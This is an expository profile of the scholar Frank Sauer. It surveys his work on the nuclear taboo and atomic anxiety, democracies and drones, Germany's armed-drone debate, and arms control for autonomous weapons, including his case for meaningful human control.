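# Frank Sauer on arms control for autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

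## Who is Frank Sauer, and what did he argue about nuclear weapons and drones?

Frank Sauer is a German scholar of international relations at Bundeswehr University Munich, one of the German armed forces' two universities. He studies nuclear weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence and robotics. Since the early 2010s he has argued for international rules on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

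Sauer studied political science, sociology, philosophy and international law at Goethe University Frankfurt, where he also took his doctorate. He completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in Munich and has held the title of Privatdozent since February 2023, according to his staff profile, the Metis Institute's *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*. He is head of research at the institute, a foresight unit of the university that writes short studies for people in politics. The studies do not give the military's official view, and Sauer's own study of unmanned systems, the Metis Institute's *Unbemannte Systeme* (2022), carries a notice that the opinions are his and not those of the defence ministry or the armed forces.

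Sauer worked on nuclear weapons first. The early entries in his *List of Publications* include a 2007 report on whether nuclear terrorism was an acute threat or a political bogeyman. He turned to robots as well around 2010, when he joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, not to be confused with the Red Cross committee, the ICRC). ICRAC is a network of scholars that formed in 2009 and held its first conference in Berlin a year later. According to *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a Nonproliferation eLearning course unit on arms control, ICRAC's warnings prompted Human Rights Watch to assemble the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. As a member of ICRAC, Sauer takes part in the debate as well as studying it.

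He also speaks to a general audience on television talk shows and in *Sicherheitshalber* ("to be on the safe side"), an award-winning German podcast. His co-hosts are Ulrike Franke, a political scientist who works on drones; Carlo Masala, a professor of international politics at the same university; and Thomas Wiegold, a defence journalist. The four discuss security and defence policy in general, including autonomous weapons.

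### Fear and the bomb

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This needs explaining because the United States later fought long and costly wars in Korea and Vietnam while holding a large nuclear arsenal, and for the first four years no other state had the bomb. Scholars have mostly given two reasons. Some credit deterrence, saying that leaders weigh costs and benefits and expect retaliation. Others, following the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, credit a nuclear taboo, a shared moral rule against using the weapons. *Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons in World Politics* (2021), a scholarly forum, frames the debate as one between a taboo and a tradition based only on prudence.

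Sauer, in *Atomic Anxiety* (2015), thought both explanations incomplete. He summarized his argument in an essay for a Johns Hopkins University workshop, published in the proceedings, *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use* (Hahn, Scouras and colleagues, 2020). Deterrence theorists, he writes there, imagine a purely cognitive decision-maker. They treat emotion mainly as a reason for deterrence to fail, which is odd because "terror" is at the root of the word "deterrence" and fear was central to early thinking on the subject. Scholars of the taboo instead imagine someone who follows norms, but they also pay little attention to emotion. Neither group explains why the threat frightens anyone or what gives the prohibition its force.

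Sauer's answer is what he calls atomic anxiety, the visceral, collective fear of mass death in nuclear war. He argues that neither deterrence nor the taboo would make sense without this fear, though he does not claim that it causes them. Both are ways of managing the fear. Deterrence uses it against an opponent, while the taboo forms when a person's own fear becomes a firm conviction that nobody should use these weapons.

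From this Sauer draws his most contentious conclusion, that the nuclear taboo hinders deterrence. Many had assumed that the two support each other. He argues that rivals who practise deterrence have to keep each other afraid. This fear strengthens the taboo, and a leader who holds to the taboo is less determined to threaten nuclear use.

Sauer takes some of his evidence from the first days of the nuclear age. Three days after Nagasaki, the American radio journalist Edward Murrow told listeners that a war had seldom left its victors so uncertain and afraid. Only the United States had nuclear weapons then and nobody could retaliate, so the fear predated mutual deterrence. Sauer also starts from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which Washington and Moscow came to the brink of nuclear war over what Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, regards as relatively minor gains. Other scholars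 had already written about fear during the crisis, but Sauer complained that nobody had systematically connected it to the general question of why states abstain from using nuclear weapons.

In the empirical chapter of *Revisiting Nuclear Non-Use*, Sauer (2015) says he picked his cases based on whether suitable source material was available. He wanted to understand how decision-makers came to abstain from using nuclear weapons, not to prove one explanation superior across a set number of cases. Because he picked the cases for their documents, they can illustrate how fear influenced a president but cannot show how often fear was decisive.

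The workshop essay examines one hypothetical case in detail, in which North Korea has fired a nuclear weapon at the American mainland or at a territory such as Guam. Anxiety surges around the world, and the nuclear taboo at first grows stronger. Sauer argues that breaking a norm erodes it only if others start to find the breach acceptable. He cites the chemical attacks in Syria, which broke the chemical weapons taboo without weakening it. Deterrence fares worse than the taboo in this scenario because it has just visibly failed.

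The United States then has to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons. Under conventional theory, it should do so quickly to make its threats credible again. But if deterrence works through fear, retaliation may not restore it, because some people respond to fear by fleeing and others by fighting. A nuclear response would also signal that even "civilized nations" find using nuclear weapons thinkable, which could start to erode the norm against their use, something the North Korean attack alone had not done. Sauer preferred a non-nuclear response but had little doubt that President Trump would choose a nuclear one.

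This argument has a weakness, because a nuclear reply would raise anxiety further, and more anxiety should strengthen the taboo. Sauer recognises the problem and answers that anxiety makes a taboo possible but not inevitable, since people can manage the same fear in other ways, as they once did with civil defence. His answer is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because either a stronger or a weaker taboo would fit it. Sauer himself calls this part of his argument very speculative.

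Paige Cone, writing for H-Net, called Sauer's book groundbreaking, and Elvira Rosert, in *International Affairs*, found that its focus on individuals and their emotions opened new perspectives for research on norms. Both assessments come from review extracts that the publisher prints with the book, which are likely to be favorable. Rosert also later became a regular co-author of Sauer's.

Sauer's main disagreement with Tannenwald is over how the nuclear taboo affects deterrence between nuclear-armed states, the case that matters most. She endorsed his book as an important challenge, but at the workshop that Hahn and colleagues documented, she still held that the taboo has reinforced deterrence between these states. In her view, the restraint of the Cold War superpowers, and the agreements in which they wrote it down, helped make deterrence stable. She does accept that the taboo has weakened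 deterrence against states without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam.

Another participant, Thomas Doyle, made a more fundamental argument. When a state refrains from using nuclear weapons because it fears reprisal, he said, it is not observing a taboo, since a taboo holds because the act is abhorrent in itself. Doyle was not replying to Sauer, but the distinction is awkward for anyone who explains the taboo by fear. Sauer's best defence is that he means dread of nuclear war as such, which is closer to revulsion than to a calculation about how an enemy would respond.

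His account also depends on the fear persisting. Tannenwald cited a 2017 survey in which 60 percent of Americans approved of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers, and she named "nuclear forgetting" as one possible reason. Rühle (2022), in *Nuclear Fears*, rejects the charge that the public has become apathetic and attributes its calm to common sense. A survey of the public would not refute Sauer, because his argument concerns the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

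### Why democracies like drones

Before the book came out, Sauer had written about a different fear, that of losing one's own soldiers. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) asked why democracies were leading the way in unmanned military aircraft. Niklas Schörnig worked at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt and, like Sauer, belonged to ICRAC. The two counted 34 countries with medium or heavy drones, of which 24 rated as democracies on a standard index. Money explains part of this, since most rich states are democracies, but even rich states have limited defence budgets and must choose what to buy. In 2004 the US Army gave up the Comanche, a fast, stealthy helicopter, in favour of drones that were then technologically inferior.

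Sauer and Schörnig's explanation starts from democratic peace theory, research on why democracies almost never fight one another. The theory goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795 that citizens who must do the fighting and paying will be very cautious about starting a war. Sauer and Schörnig read this as a description of people weighing the burdens of war, whereas many readers took it to mean that democracies are peaceful. If those burdens shrink, the same citizens may agree to a war they would otherwise have refused, especially against a non-democracy.

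Drones promise to make war cheaper, because they need no life-support systems and their pilots cost less to train. They also keep soldiers out of harm's way, which matters a great deal in "wars of choice" such as humanitarian interventions, where public support falls as soldiers die. Their use also appears consistent with the laws of war, because a drone can circle for hours until the moment is right and can fly lower than a commander would send a pilot. In the air war over Yugoslavia, NATO crews bombed less accurately because they had to stay above a minimum height to avoid Serbian fire. These advantages make the drone look like what the article's subtitle calls a "silver bullet" for democratic governments.

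Sauer and his co-author doubted every part of the promise. A single Predator or Reaper, the main American armed drones, needed up to 170 people to operate it and handle its images. Democracies paid to develop drones, and others copied them. By 2010, China could show around 25 models at arms fairs. Estimates of civilian deaths in the Afghan–Pakistani border region varied widely, but they suggested that the strikes were less precise than their supporters had hoped.

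Sauer and Schörnig saw autonomy as the next step in the same development. Operators were already turning from pilots into supervisors of several aircraft at once. Advocates of robots offered democracies something still more appealing, a machine free of stress and fatigue that would obey the law of war better than a soldier does. Sauer and Schörnig argued that "autonomy begets autonomy," because once some weapons decide at machine speed, a human who has to approve each step becomes a military handicap. They noted that a few fully autonomous systems already existed, among them the American Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles at close range.

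They worried about how drones affect the decision to go to war. Their main example is Libya in 2011, when the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress's authorisation because the operation was limited and put no American ground troops at risk. This supports their point about riskless war, but it applies as much to air power in general as to drones. The American campaign of targeted killing is better evidence. In *Killing by Drones*, Rudolf concludes that having drones available appears to have lowered the threshold for using them and widened the range of targets. He writes that without drones, Washington would hardly have gone to the trouble of sending teams to arrest or kill the same people in Yemen.

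Sauer and Schörnig also expected robot arms races, but a decade later this had not happened with armed drones. In an arms race, each side's purchases drive the other's. Franke (2021), Sauer's podcast colleague, found that many states were buying armed drones, but very few were doing so because an enemy had them.

The article argues that unmanned systems do not violate international law as such and can protect people. It stops short of calling for a prohibition and instead proposes that democracies first hold a sober public debate, with arms control among the options.

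### Germany's dispute over armed drones

Germany was just beginning to debate armed drones at the time. In August 2012 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, said that the Bundeswehr wanted them. It would lease them until 2015, then buy its own, and from 2020 fly a European model that Germany would develop with Britain and France, as Daase (2012) reported in *Die Drohnen des Herrn de Maizière*. In January 2013 the government told parliament that such aircraft would protect ground forces and keep an enemy under constant threat, according to SWP (2013), a Berlin research institute. Two months later Schörnig (2013), in *Vom Ende her denken! Woran es der deutschen Drohnendebatte mangelt*, suspected that the debate was a sham because the government had essentially made up its mind, though the decision took another nine years.

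Sauer's main contribution was a 2014 journal article titled "Einstiegsdrohnen", or "gateway drones", a pun on *Einstiegsdroge*, the German for a gateway drug. The pun expresses a worry also raised in "Killer Drones", that a military used to killing by remote control may move on to machines that kill without it. He had used a similar image in a 2013 essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's volume *High-Tech-Kriege*, asking in the title whether the drone was turning from a practice target into a killer robot.

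The Federal Academy for Security Policy (2015), a government training centre, published a paper that rejected this kind of inference. The paper argues that people who want remotely piloted combat drones today do not automatically want autonomous ones tomorrow, and notes that Bundeswehr leaders had spoken out against autonomous killing and that the Pentagon had set its own limits. This is right about intentions, but the mechanism in "Killer Drones" does not depend on them, because the pressure to act quickly would affect well-meaning commanders too. Whether they would give in depends on the rules that bind them, and Sauer went on to demand such rules.

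Sauer sought to restrict autonomy in weapons, not armed drones as such. *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (Sauer, 2018) proposes that the Bundeswehr let software pick out targets only if a human approves each one before the attack, with an exception for certain defensive systems. A remotely piloted drone meets this requirement.

The defence ministry (BMVg 2020) described its plans in similar terms, assuring parliament in July 2020 that a military superior would decide on every use of a drone's weapons, that crews would normally sit near the area of operations, and that they could break off an attack at any time. The aircraft was the Israeli Heron TP. Answering questions from the public, the ministry said that drones could protect field camps by spotting preparations for rocket fire, and that arming the Heron was up to the Bundestag. Opponents were alarmed after a committee hearing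 that October, and Frey (2021) called for sharp protest from churches and the peace movement in *Kampfdrohnen!?*.

In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then the junior partner in government, withheld their consent to arming the drones. A year later they led a new coalition that agreed to it, and in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag's budget committee released the money for the Heron TP's munitions. By May 2024 the Christian Democrats were asking parliament, in CDU/CSU's *Aufbau einer Drohnenarmee* (2024), for a "drone army".

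### Autonomy as something a weapon does

Sauer uses the targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, to explain where remote control ends and autonomy begins. The cycle divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, select, engage and assess a target. Nonproliferation eLearning gives an example from the 2019 Dubai Airshow, where the head of the US Air Force presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite detected the ship, and its data went to surveillance and command aircraft and then to a destroyer, which had the task of firing a missile. A human made a decision only at the destroyer, and machines handled the other steps among themselves.

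Selecting and engaging the target are the steps that matter most legally and ethically, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls them the "critical functions". Sauer, the ICRC and the US government share a functional view of autonomy, in which a weapon is fully autonomous when it completes the targeting cycle under the control of its software alone. Autonomy in this sense describes how a weapon performs certain steps of an attack rather than a class of weapon, and it does not require advanced AI.

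The Patriot air-defence system, which the Bundeswehr also uses, can select and engage incoming missiles without human intervention. By this definition it counts as fully autonomous, although it has been in service for decades and hardly anyone objects to it. Sauer admits that this result is counterintuitive. He does not object to Patriot, because it defends against lifeless objects under extreme time pressure. He is concerned about the same function in mobile weapons that attack people, or the vehicles and aircraft they sit in. A list of autonomous weapons would not address this concern, because armies can retrofit old systems with new software and will be able to switch the autonomy of many new ones on and off.

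Diplomats have struggled with this point. Since 2014, states have discussed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. The Group of Governmental Experts conducts the talks. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement. In 2018, when 26 countries were calling for a ban and the United States and Russia strongly opposed any regulation, Sauer wrote that the search for a definition separating autonomous weapons from all others had become an excuse for "a lot of heel-dragging".

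## Why does Sauer think autonomous weapons need international rules?

Sauer expects autonomous weapons to be very useful to the armies that have them, but he wants international rules because he thinks the risks are greater than the benefits. He weighs the two most fully in *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021), where he is generous about the benefits.

### What armies stand to gain

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or hijack and which may give away the drone's position. The link also delays the drone's response to its operator. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself avoids these problems, and Sauer thinks the gain in speed is probably the main reason armies want autonomy. One soldier could also direct dozens or hundreds of machines. In *Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, a study of what autonomy means for American security, Hansen and Sauer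 (2019) add that such weapons could operate where communication is difficult, as in the deep sea or the vast western Pacific.

Advocates also hope autonomous weapons will make war more humane, partly because a machine with no instinct to save itself can wait longer before returning fire. Sauer wrote in 2021 that the technology could not yet make war more lawful but might eventually. He does not want armies to give up autonomy altogether. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, he says the Bundeswehr should keep using it and calls it neither new nor problematic in itself.

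In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Sauer (2016) wrote that only precursors and demonstrators of autonomous weapons existed, and saw this as a chance to ban the weapons before anyone had them. At the time he classed defensive guns such as Phalanx as "automatic" rather than autonomous. By 2019 he had dropped that distinction as unworkable and counted the Israeli Harpy as an autonomous weapon already in service. The Harpy is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Its targets are air-defence radars.

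### How two swarms could start a war

Most of the early debate concerned law and ethics. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, examined how the weapons would affect peace between major powers. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund and a fellow member of ICRAC. Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to build up arms against each other or to strike first in a crisis. During the Cold War, missiles with several independently aimed warheads weakened this stability in both respects, by fuelling the arms race and raising fears of a first strike. Each side came under pressure to launch on warning, before the other's warheads arrived 10 to 30 minutes later.

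Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons could have a similar effect, partly because they spread so easily. A nuclear weapon requires ores, centrifuges and an enormous state programme. Autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy at almost no cost or steal over a network. Universities and commercial firms develop much of it. When they wrote, the price of the laser sensors used in driverless cars had just fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer thought that any country already developing remotely controlled armed drones could give them some autonomy. If a leading state fielded such weapons, others would very likely follow.

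Even a reluctant government would feel this pressure. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said in March 2016 that his country would delegate lethal authority to machines only where humans react too slowly, such as in cyber warfare, but that a less scrupulous competitor might force it to reconsider. In an interview with International Reports, a journal of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Sauer calls this a classic security dilemma. A state that is unsure what its rival will do builds the weapon to be safe, the rival does the same, and both face a danger that neither can remove alone. This is his main reason for wanting the rules to be international.

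Sauer often calls the result an arms race, by which he usually means a race for autonomy in weapons. In 2016 he cited AI researchers who had warned of a "military AI arms race", and wrote that the world might already be heading for an "autonomy arms race". Other German scholars object to the broader phrase "AI arms race". Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“*, see real competition over AI but no classic arms race. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, think the metaphor distorts how AI develops and prefer to speak of a geopolitical innovation race. Their criticism hardly affects Sauer's narrower usage. Armed drones are a harder case for him, because they spread widely even though few buyers were reacting to an enemy's purchases. To expect a race this time, he has to assume that autonomous weapons will fight each other, which Reaper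 drones never had to do, and that the slower one will lose.

Speed also removes people from the decision. Engineers call a human "on the loop" if they can still step in and stop the machine. Hansen and Sauer argue that this control is an illusion in fast combat, and they borrow a comparison with an inattentive driver who suddenly has to take the wheel at highway speed. They also find a contradiction in American policy. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can get the full advantage of autonomy only if no human slows the weapon down.

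Altmann and Sauer then imagine a severe political crisis in which two rivals fear war and have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, either by evading or by firing before the swarm is lost. If one side's software mistakes sun glint for the flame of a rocket and counter-attacks, the other swarm comes under real fire and shoots back. A sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could set off the same exchange, and the two governments would be fighting although neither had decided to. They could not have rehearsed this exchange, because rivals do not test their software against each other and nobody can work out every possible outcome in advance.

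Something like this already happens in markets. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading contributed to a collapse in share prices until circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority above states can step in the way a stock exchange can.

The comparison shows that programs can interact in ways their makers did not foresee, but it is weak evidence of how often swarms would start a war, because trading programs meet constantly and hostile swarms would meet rarely. Programmers could also instruct a swarm to evade and hold its fire. Altmann and Sauer doubt that armies would risk losing a swarm by delaying, but they also describe future drones as cheap and disposable, which would make such a loss easier to bear. Sauer also cites a more relevant wargame at the RAND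 Corporation, an American research institute, in which players set simulated forces to "full auto" to signal resolve. In one case, the machines used force in a situation nobody had anticipated, although the humans had not meant to fight.

The authors think that, apart from the danger of accidents, swarms would tempt governments to attack on purpose, because these weapons spare soldiers' lives, cost little and are hard to defend against. They admit that none of these features is radically new and base their argument on the combination.

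### The link to nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, sunlight on clouds and training tapes loaded by mistake caused false alarms of nuclear attack. People had time to check and held back. Sauer's favourite example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles. Petrov knew the warning system was new, thought so few missiles made no sense as a first strike, and had a gut feeling that the alarm was false. Sauer's 2021 article places this during the NATO exercise Able Archer, which took place about six weeks later.

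Sauer thinks it fairly safe to assume that no state will soon let a machine make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Military applications of AI* (2019), his chapter in a volume on nuclear risk from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, he worries more about "entanglement", in which conventional weapons threaten nuclear ones or the systems that control them. One example is Sea Hunter, an unmanned American ship that can find and follow submarines. States rely on submarines with nuclear missiles to retaliate after a surprise attack. A government that no longer trusts them to survive may feel it must use its weapons or lose them. Swarms of small drones might likewise help an attacker find mobile missile launchers. In 2018 the United States also signalled that it might answer a major non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, a position Russia already held.

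Sauer concedes that Sea Hunter will not upset the nuclear order by itself, and that experts dispute whether submarines will ever become easy to find. But he thinks the perception of a threat is enough to sow distrust. This fear makes leaders act faster, whereas the fear described in *Atomic Anxiety* holds them back from using nuclear weapons.

Parts of the chapter are out of date. In 2019 Sauer described machine learning as "greedy", "brittle", "opaque" and limited to extremely narrow tasks, and he did not expect machines to match Petrov's judgment in the foreseeable future. General-purpose models have since become far less narrow, and an argument about what machines cannot do may no longer hold when they improve. The case of the two swarms is less affected by such progress because it depends on speed and on secrecy between rivals, although better software would mistake sun glint for a rocket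 less often.

### Would autonomy make deterrence stronger?

Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist, reaches a different conclusion in another chapter of the SIPRI volume. He argues that combat drones for a war between major powers almost have to be autonomous, because the enemy would jam or disrupt their satellite links. Remotely controlled aircraft might therefore fail when air forces most needed them. Bronk thinks that destroying radars or fighter aircraft in such a war requires little subtle legal judgment, and he suggests that a human could still approve each shot wherever the connection works.

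He too expects drones of this kind to increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons early. But he asks whether shooting down an uncrewed aircraft might be more likely yet slightly less escalatory, because nobody dies. If so, a clash between two swarms might end with only drones destroyed. Altmann and Sauer do not show why it would have to escalate further.

The two sides draw opposite lessons from Iran's capture of a stealthy American drone in 2011. Bronk says the Iranians overrode the drone's command link, which he sees as a reason for autonomy. Sauer sees the incident as a reason against it, because the Iranians seem to have fed the drone false position data while it was navigating by itself.

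Autonomy might also deter attacks. Hansen and Sauer list this among the benefits for the United States, because an army in which each soldier commands many machines looks more formidable. The RAND players switched to full autonomy for much the same reason. A threat is more credible when nobody can call it off, but this also makes it impossible to stop an attack launched by mistake.

Hansen and Sauer conclude that autonomous weapons will not make even the United States safer in the medium and long run. They chose the United States because it led the field and was especially keen on the weapons, so a negative result there would be especially significant. They argue that its lead would not last and that its forces would face swarms of cheap drones as well as faults in their own software. Even good programmers leave 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every thousand lines of code, which adds up to thousands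 of errors in a modern fighter jet. But Hansen and Sauer do not weigh these risks against the benefits, so a reader who fears a Chinese attack more than an accident could accept that all the risks are real and still want the weapons.

Much of this debate rests on hypothetical cases. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys, who also thought that scholars had neglected the strategic effects of autonomy, constructed five scenarios of a crisis between the United States and an adversary. Such scenarios can show how a war might start, but not how likely a war is.

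### Human dignity

Altmann and Sauer admit that the escalation they describe would not occur if only one side had autonomous weapons. An army could use them against insurgents without any risk of two swarms triggering each other's attacks. Sauer's ethical argument also applies to this case.

Sauer's case for international rules begins with a criticism of his own allies' argument. The humanitarian law principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Campaigners won bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions by showing that these weapons harm civilians indiscriminately, and opponents of autonomous weapons adopted the same argument. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer agree that machines could not make the distinction at the time. But they thought it unlikely, not impossible, that technology would one day solve the problem, and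 the case for a ban would then collapse. The argument also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe. States might respond by merely restricting the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas.

The two would put human dignity first. An algorithm that selects a person as a target matches sensor data to a pattern, with no conception of what it means to take a life. In their view, this treats a human being as an object by reducing the victim to a data point. Better accuracy would not help, because even a perfect weapon that spared every civilian would still treat every soldier this way. *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, an essay that tests the argument, counts it among the strongest objections to autonomous weapons for this reason.

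Sauer added in 2021 that people who kill in war owe it to their victims to recognise them as human and to carry the decision on their conscience. He allows a narrow exception for self-defence. If missiles and perhaps crewed aircraft attacked a frigate all at once, its crew could rely on autonomous fire to survive, even if this endangered a pilot.

Sauer finds legal support in Germany, whose constitution declares human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been using the passengers as mere instruments to save others. The ruling does not apply well to soldiers, however, because the court was protecting people who had no part in the attack. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board.

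Some critics find dignity too vague to build a law on. Deane-Peter Baker called the objection awkward in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). Sharkey (2018), who opposes autonomous weapons herself, examined the doubts about relying on dignity. Rosert and Sauer answer both by name. They say the law of war already depends on vague ideas, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering, and that even "civilian" is hard to define. This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, but military lawyers have long experience applying those terms to attacks and little experience applying dignity.

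The authors also note that Sharkey concedes an appeal to dignity "evokes a strong visceral response", and they cite a poll in which 71 percent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. These reactions give campaigners a good reason to use the argument, but they do not show that it is sound.

A harder objection is that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a ban would protect the dignity of combatants but let more civilians die, and those civilians have dignity too. Rosert and Sauer reply to three objections in their article, but not to this one. They say only that an argument from dignity withstands challenges based on consequences better than a legal argument does. Sauer can answer that nobody has yet shown that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, and that an accidental war would kill civilians as well. But then he is weighing consequences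 again, which the appeal to dignity was supposed to make unnecessary.

The most common reply is that being killed by a missile is no more dignified. An artillery shell does not recognise anyone's humanity, and its victims cannot plead with it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, a paper by a philosopher, argues that the dignity objection needs a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with dignity. It finds that advocates of a ban have not agreed on one. Reducing people to data points does not meet this test, because Harpy, an autonomous weapon that attacks radars, need not represent people as data, and a human operator may well order a missile strike based on data alone.

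Rosert and Sauer argue that the difference lies in the decision to kill. Somebody chose to fire the missile and has to live with that choice, and a society that hands this burden to machines risks losing touch with its humanitarian norms. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects to saying that machines "decide" anything. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that autonomous weapons deserve scrutiny anyway because they change what human decision-makers do. This is the better argument for Sauer too, but it makes the contrast with older weapons a matter of degree. A gunner who shells a map square may know nothing about the people in it, and an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has also made a choice. The dignity argument therefore needs an account of how much a person must know about a target, and how closely that person must direct the attack,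 before the killing counts as a human decision.

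## Why does Sauer want a duty of human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons?

Sauer wants to require meaningful human control, which means that people must understand and influence an attack enough to decide on it and answer for it. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. In October 2016 Sauer was still calling for a "ban" on autonomous weapons. By 2021 he deliberately wrote "regulation" instead, because he expected a treaty to create a duty rather than outlaw a category of weapons.

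Sauer concedes that a ban and a duty of human control may amount to much the same thing, since a weapon that nobody controls would breach the duty. But to agree on a ban, states must first say which weapons it covers, whereas to agree on a duty, they must say what people have to do in an attack, whatever weapon they use.

### Five levels of control

Sauer worked out much of this while leading a task force set up in 2017 by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party. His four colleagues came from law, robotics, anthropology and philosophy. In their 2018 report, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues thought that diplomats had confused themselves by asking how autonomous a machine is. They asked instead what the human does, and described that role using five levels that one of them, Noel Sharkey, had adapted from a 1978 scale for remotely operated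 undersea machines.

| Level | Who does what | Verdict of Amoroso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before every attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human has the time and knowledge to judge them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | The minimum, although operators tend to trust the software |
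| 4 | Software selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks by itself | Unacceptable, except against incoming munitions |

The exception covers systems such as MANTIS, a German gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A soldier normally approves each engagement, but MANTIS can also fire by itself, and in an emergency nobody has time to veto it. The authors accept this if the gun stays in a fixed position, operators watch it and can shut it down, and its design makes it nearly impossible to use against people. They reject letting such a system work out where a shell came from and pass the position to another weapon that would fire back at once. The attackers may have left the mortar in a residential area and fired it by remote control, so a commander must first find out who is there.

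Level 3 is the weak point of the scheme. In a 2004 experiment on controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles, operators who only had to approve the computer's choice did significantly worse when that choice was wrong than operators who picked from a list. This tendency to accept a machine's proposal is called automation bias. The report mainly recommends that a human deliberate before each individual attack, which is level 1, but its detailed proposals allow the Bundeswehr to go up to level 3. A soldier could therefore comply with the detailed proposals by approving one attack after another, and might well not deliberate before each one.

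The task force wanted Germany to write meaningful human control into national law and keep pressing for an international ban. Two years later, Sauer advised campaigners to stop putting the ban first.

### What worked against landmines and lasers

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, asked whether the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had chosen the right strategy. The article won the 2022 Bernard Brodie Prize from its journal, Contemporary Security Policy. Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with two successful ones, against blinding laser weapons and against anti-personnel landmines. States banned the lasers inside the CCW in 1995 and the mines outside it in 1997. Drawing on research into how international norms arise, they compared how the campaigns presented the issue, whom they mobilised or put under pressure, and where they sought an agreement.

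An effective message is simple, concrete and emotional. Armies had long regarded landmines as legal and useful. Campaigners changed that view with casualty figures from field hospitals, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies which found that mines had little effect on the outcome of a conflict. Laser weapons had few victims to photograph. In the 1970s diplomats discussed them as one of several "future weapons", which seemed less urgent than napalm. A ban gained support once its supporters treated lasers separately and spoke about blindness, which anyone can imagine.

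Rosert and Sauer found no comparable message against autonomous weapons. Many kinds of weapon can operate autonomously, so autonomous weapons cause no typical injury, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. The name "killer robots" attracts journalists, who illustrate their reports with the Terminator, but it also helps opponents dismiss the subject as science fiction. The legal case is also weaker. Campaigners could argue that mines violate the principle of distinction and that blinding lasers cause unnecessary suffering, but autonomous weapons need not do either. They do violate human control, but that was not yet a binding principle.

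The campaign had mobilised people well. By May 2020 it united 160 organisations in 66 countries, and it had taught diplomats a good deal about robotics. But only 30 CCW members supported a ban, most of them from the Global South, and Austria was the only one from the European Union. Sweden and France had led the effort against lasers, and Canada had led the one against mines, but no state had taken that role for autonomous weapons.

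The choice of forum also differed. The Red Cross prepared the laser ban with four expert meetings and quiet persuasion. The United States at first opposed the ban, then became a leading supporter and got the narrow text it wanted, which covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. CCW talks on landmines produced only restrictions, so Canada invited willing states to separate talks where a two-thirds majority could decide. The campaign against killer robots, frustrated with the CCW, was considering a similar move. Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early because the campaign had so few supporters and no state leading it. But by their own account, only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster munitions when Norway took that issue out of the CCW, and those talks succeeded. They answer that the 25 included several European middle powers.

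They conclude that the campaign copied a message and a choice of forum that do not suit autonomous weapons. They recommend that it emphasize human dignity over the danger to civilians, call for a duty of human control instead of a ban, and try to get the CCW to vote by majority. They point out that consensus is the custom there but that the convention does not strictly require it.

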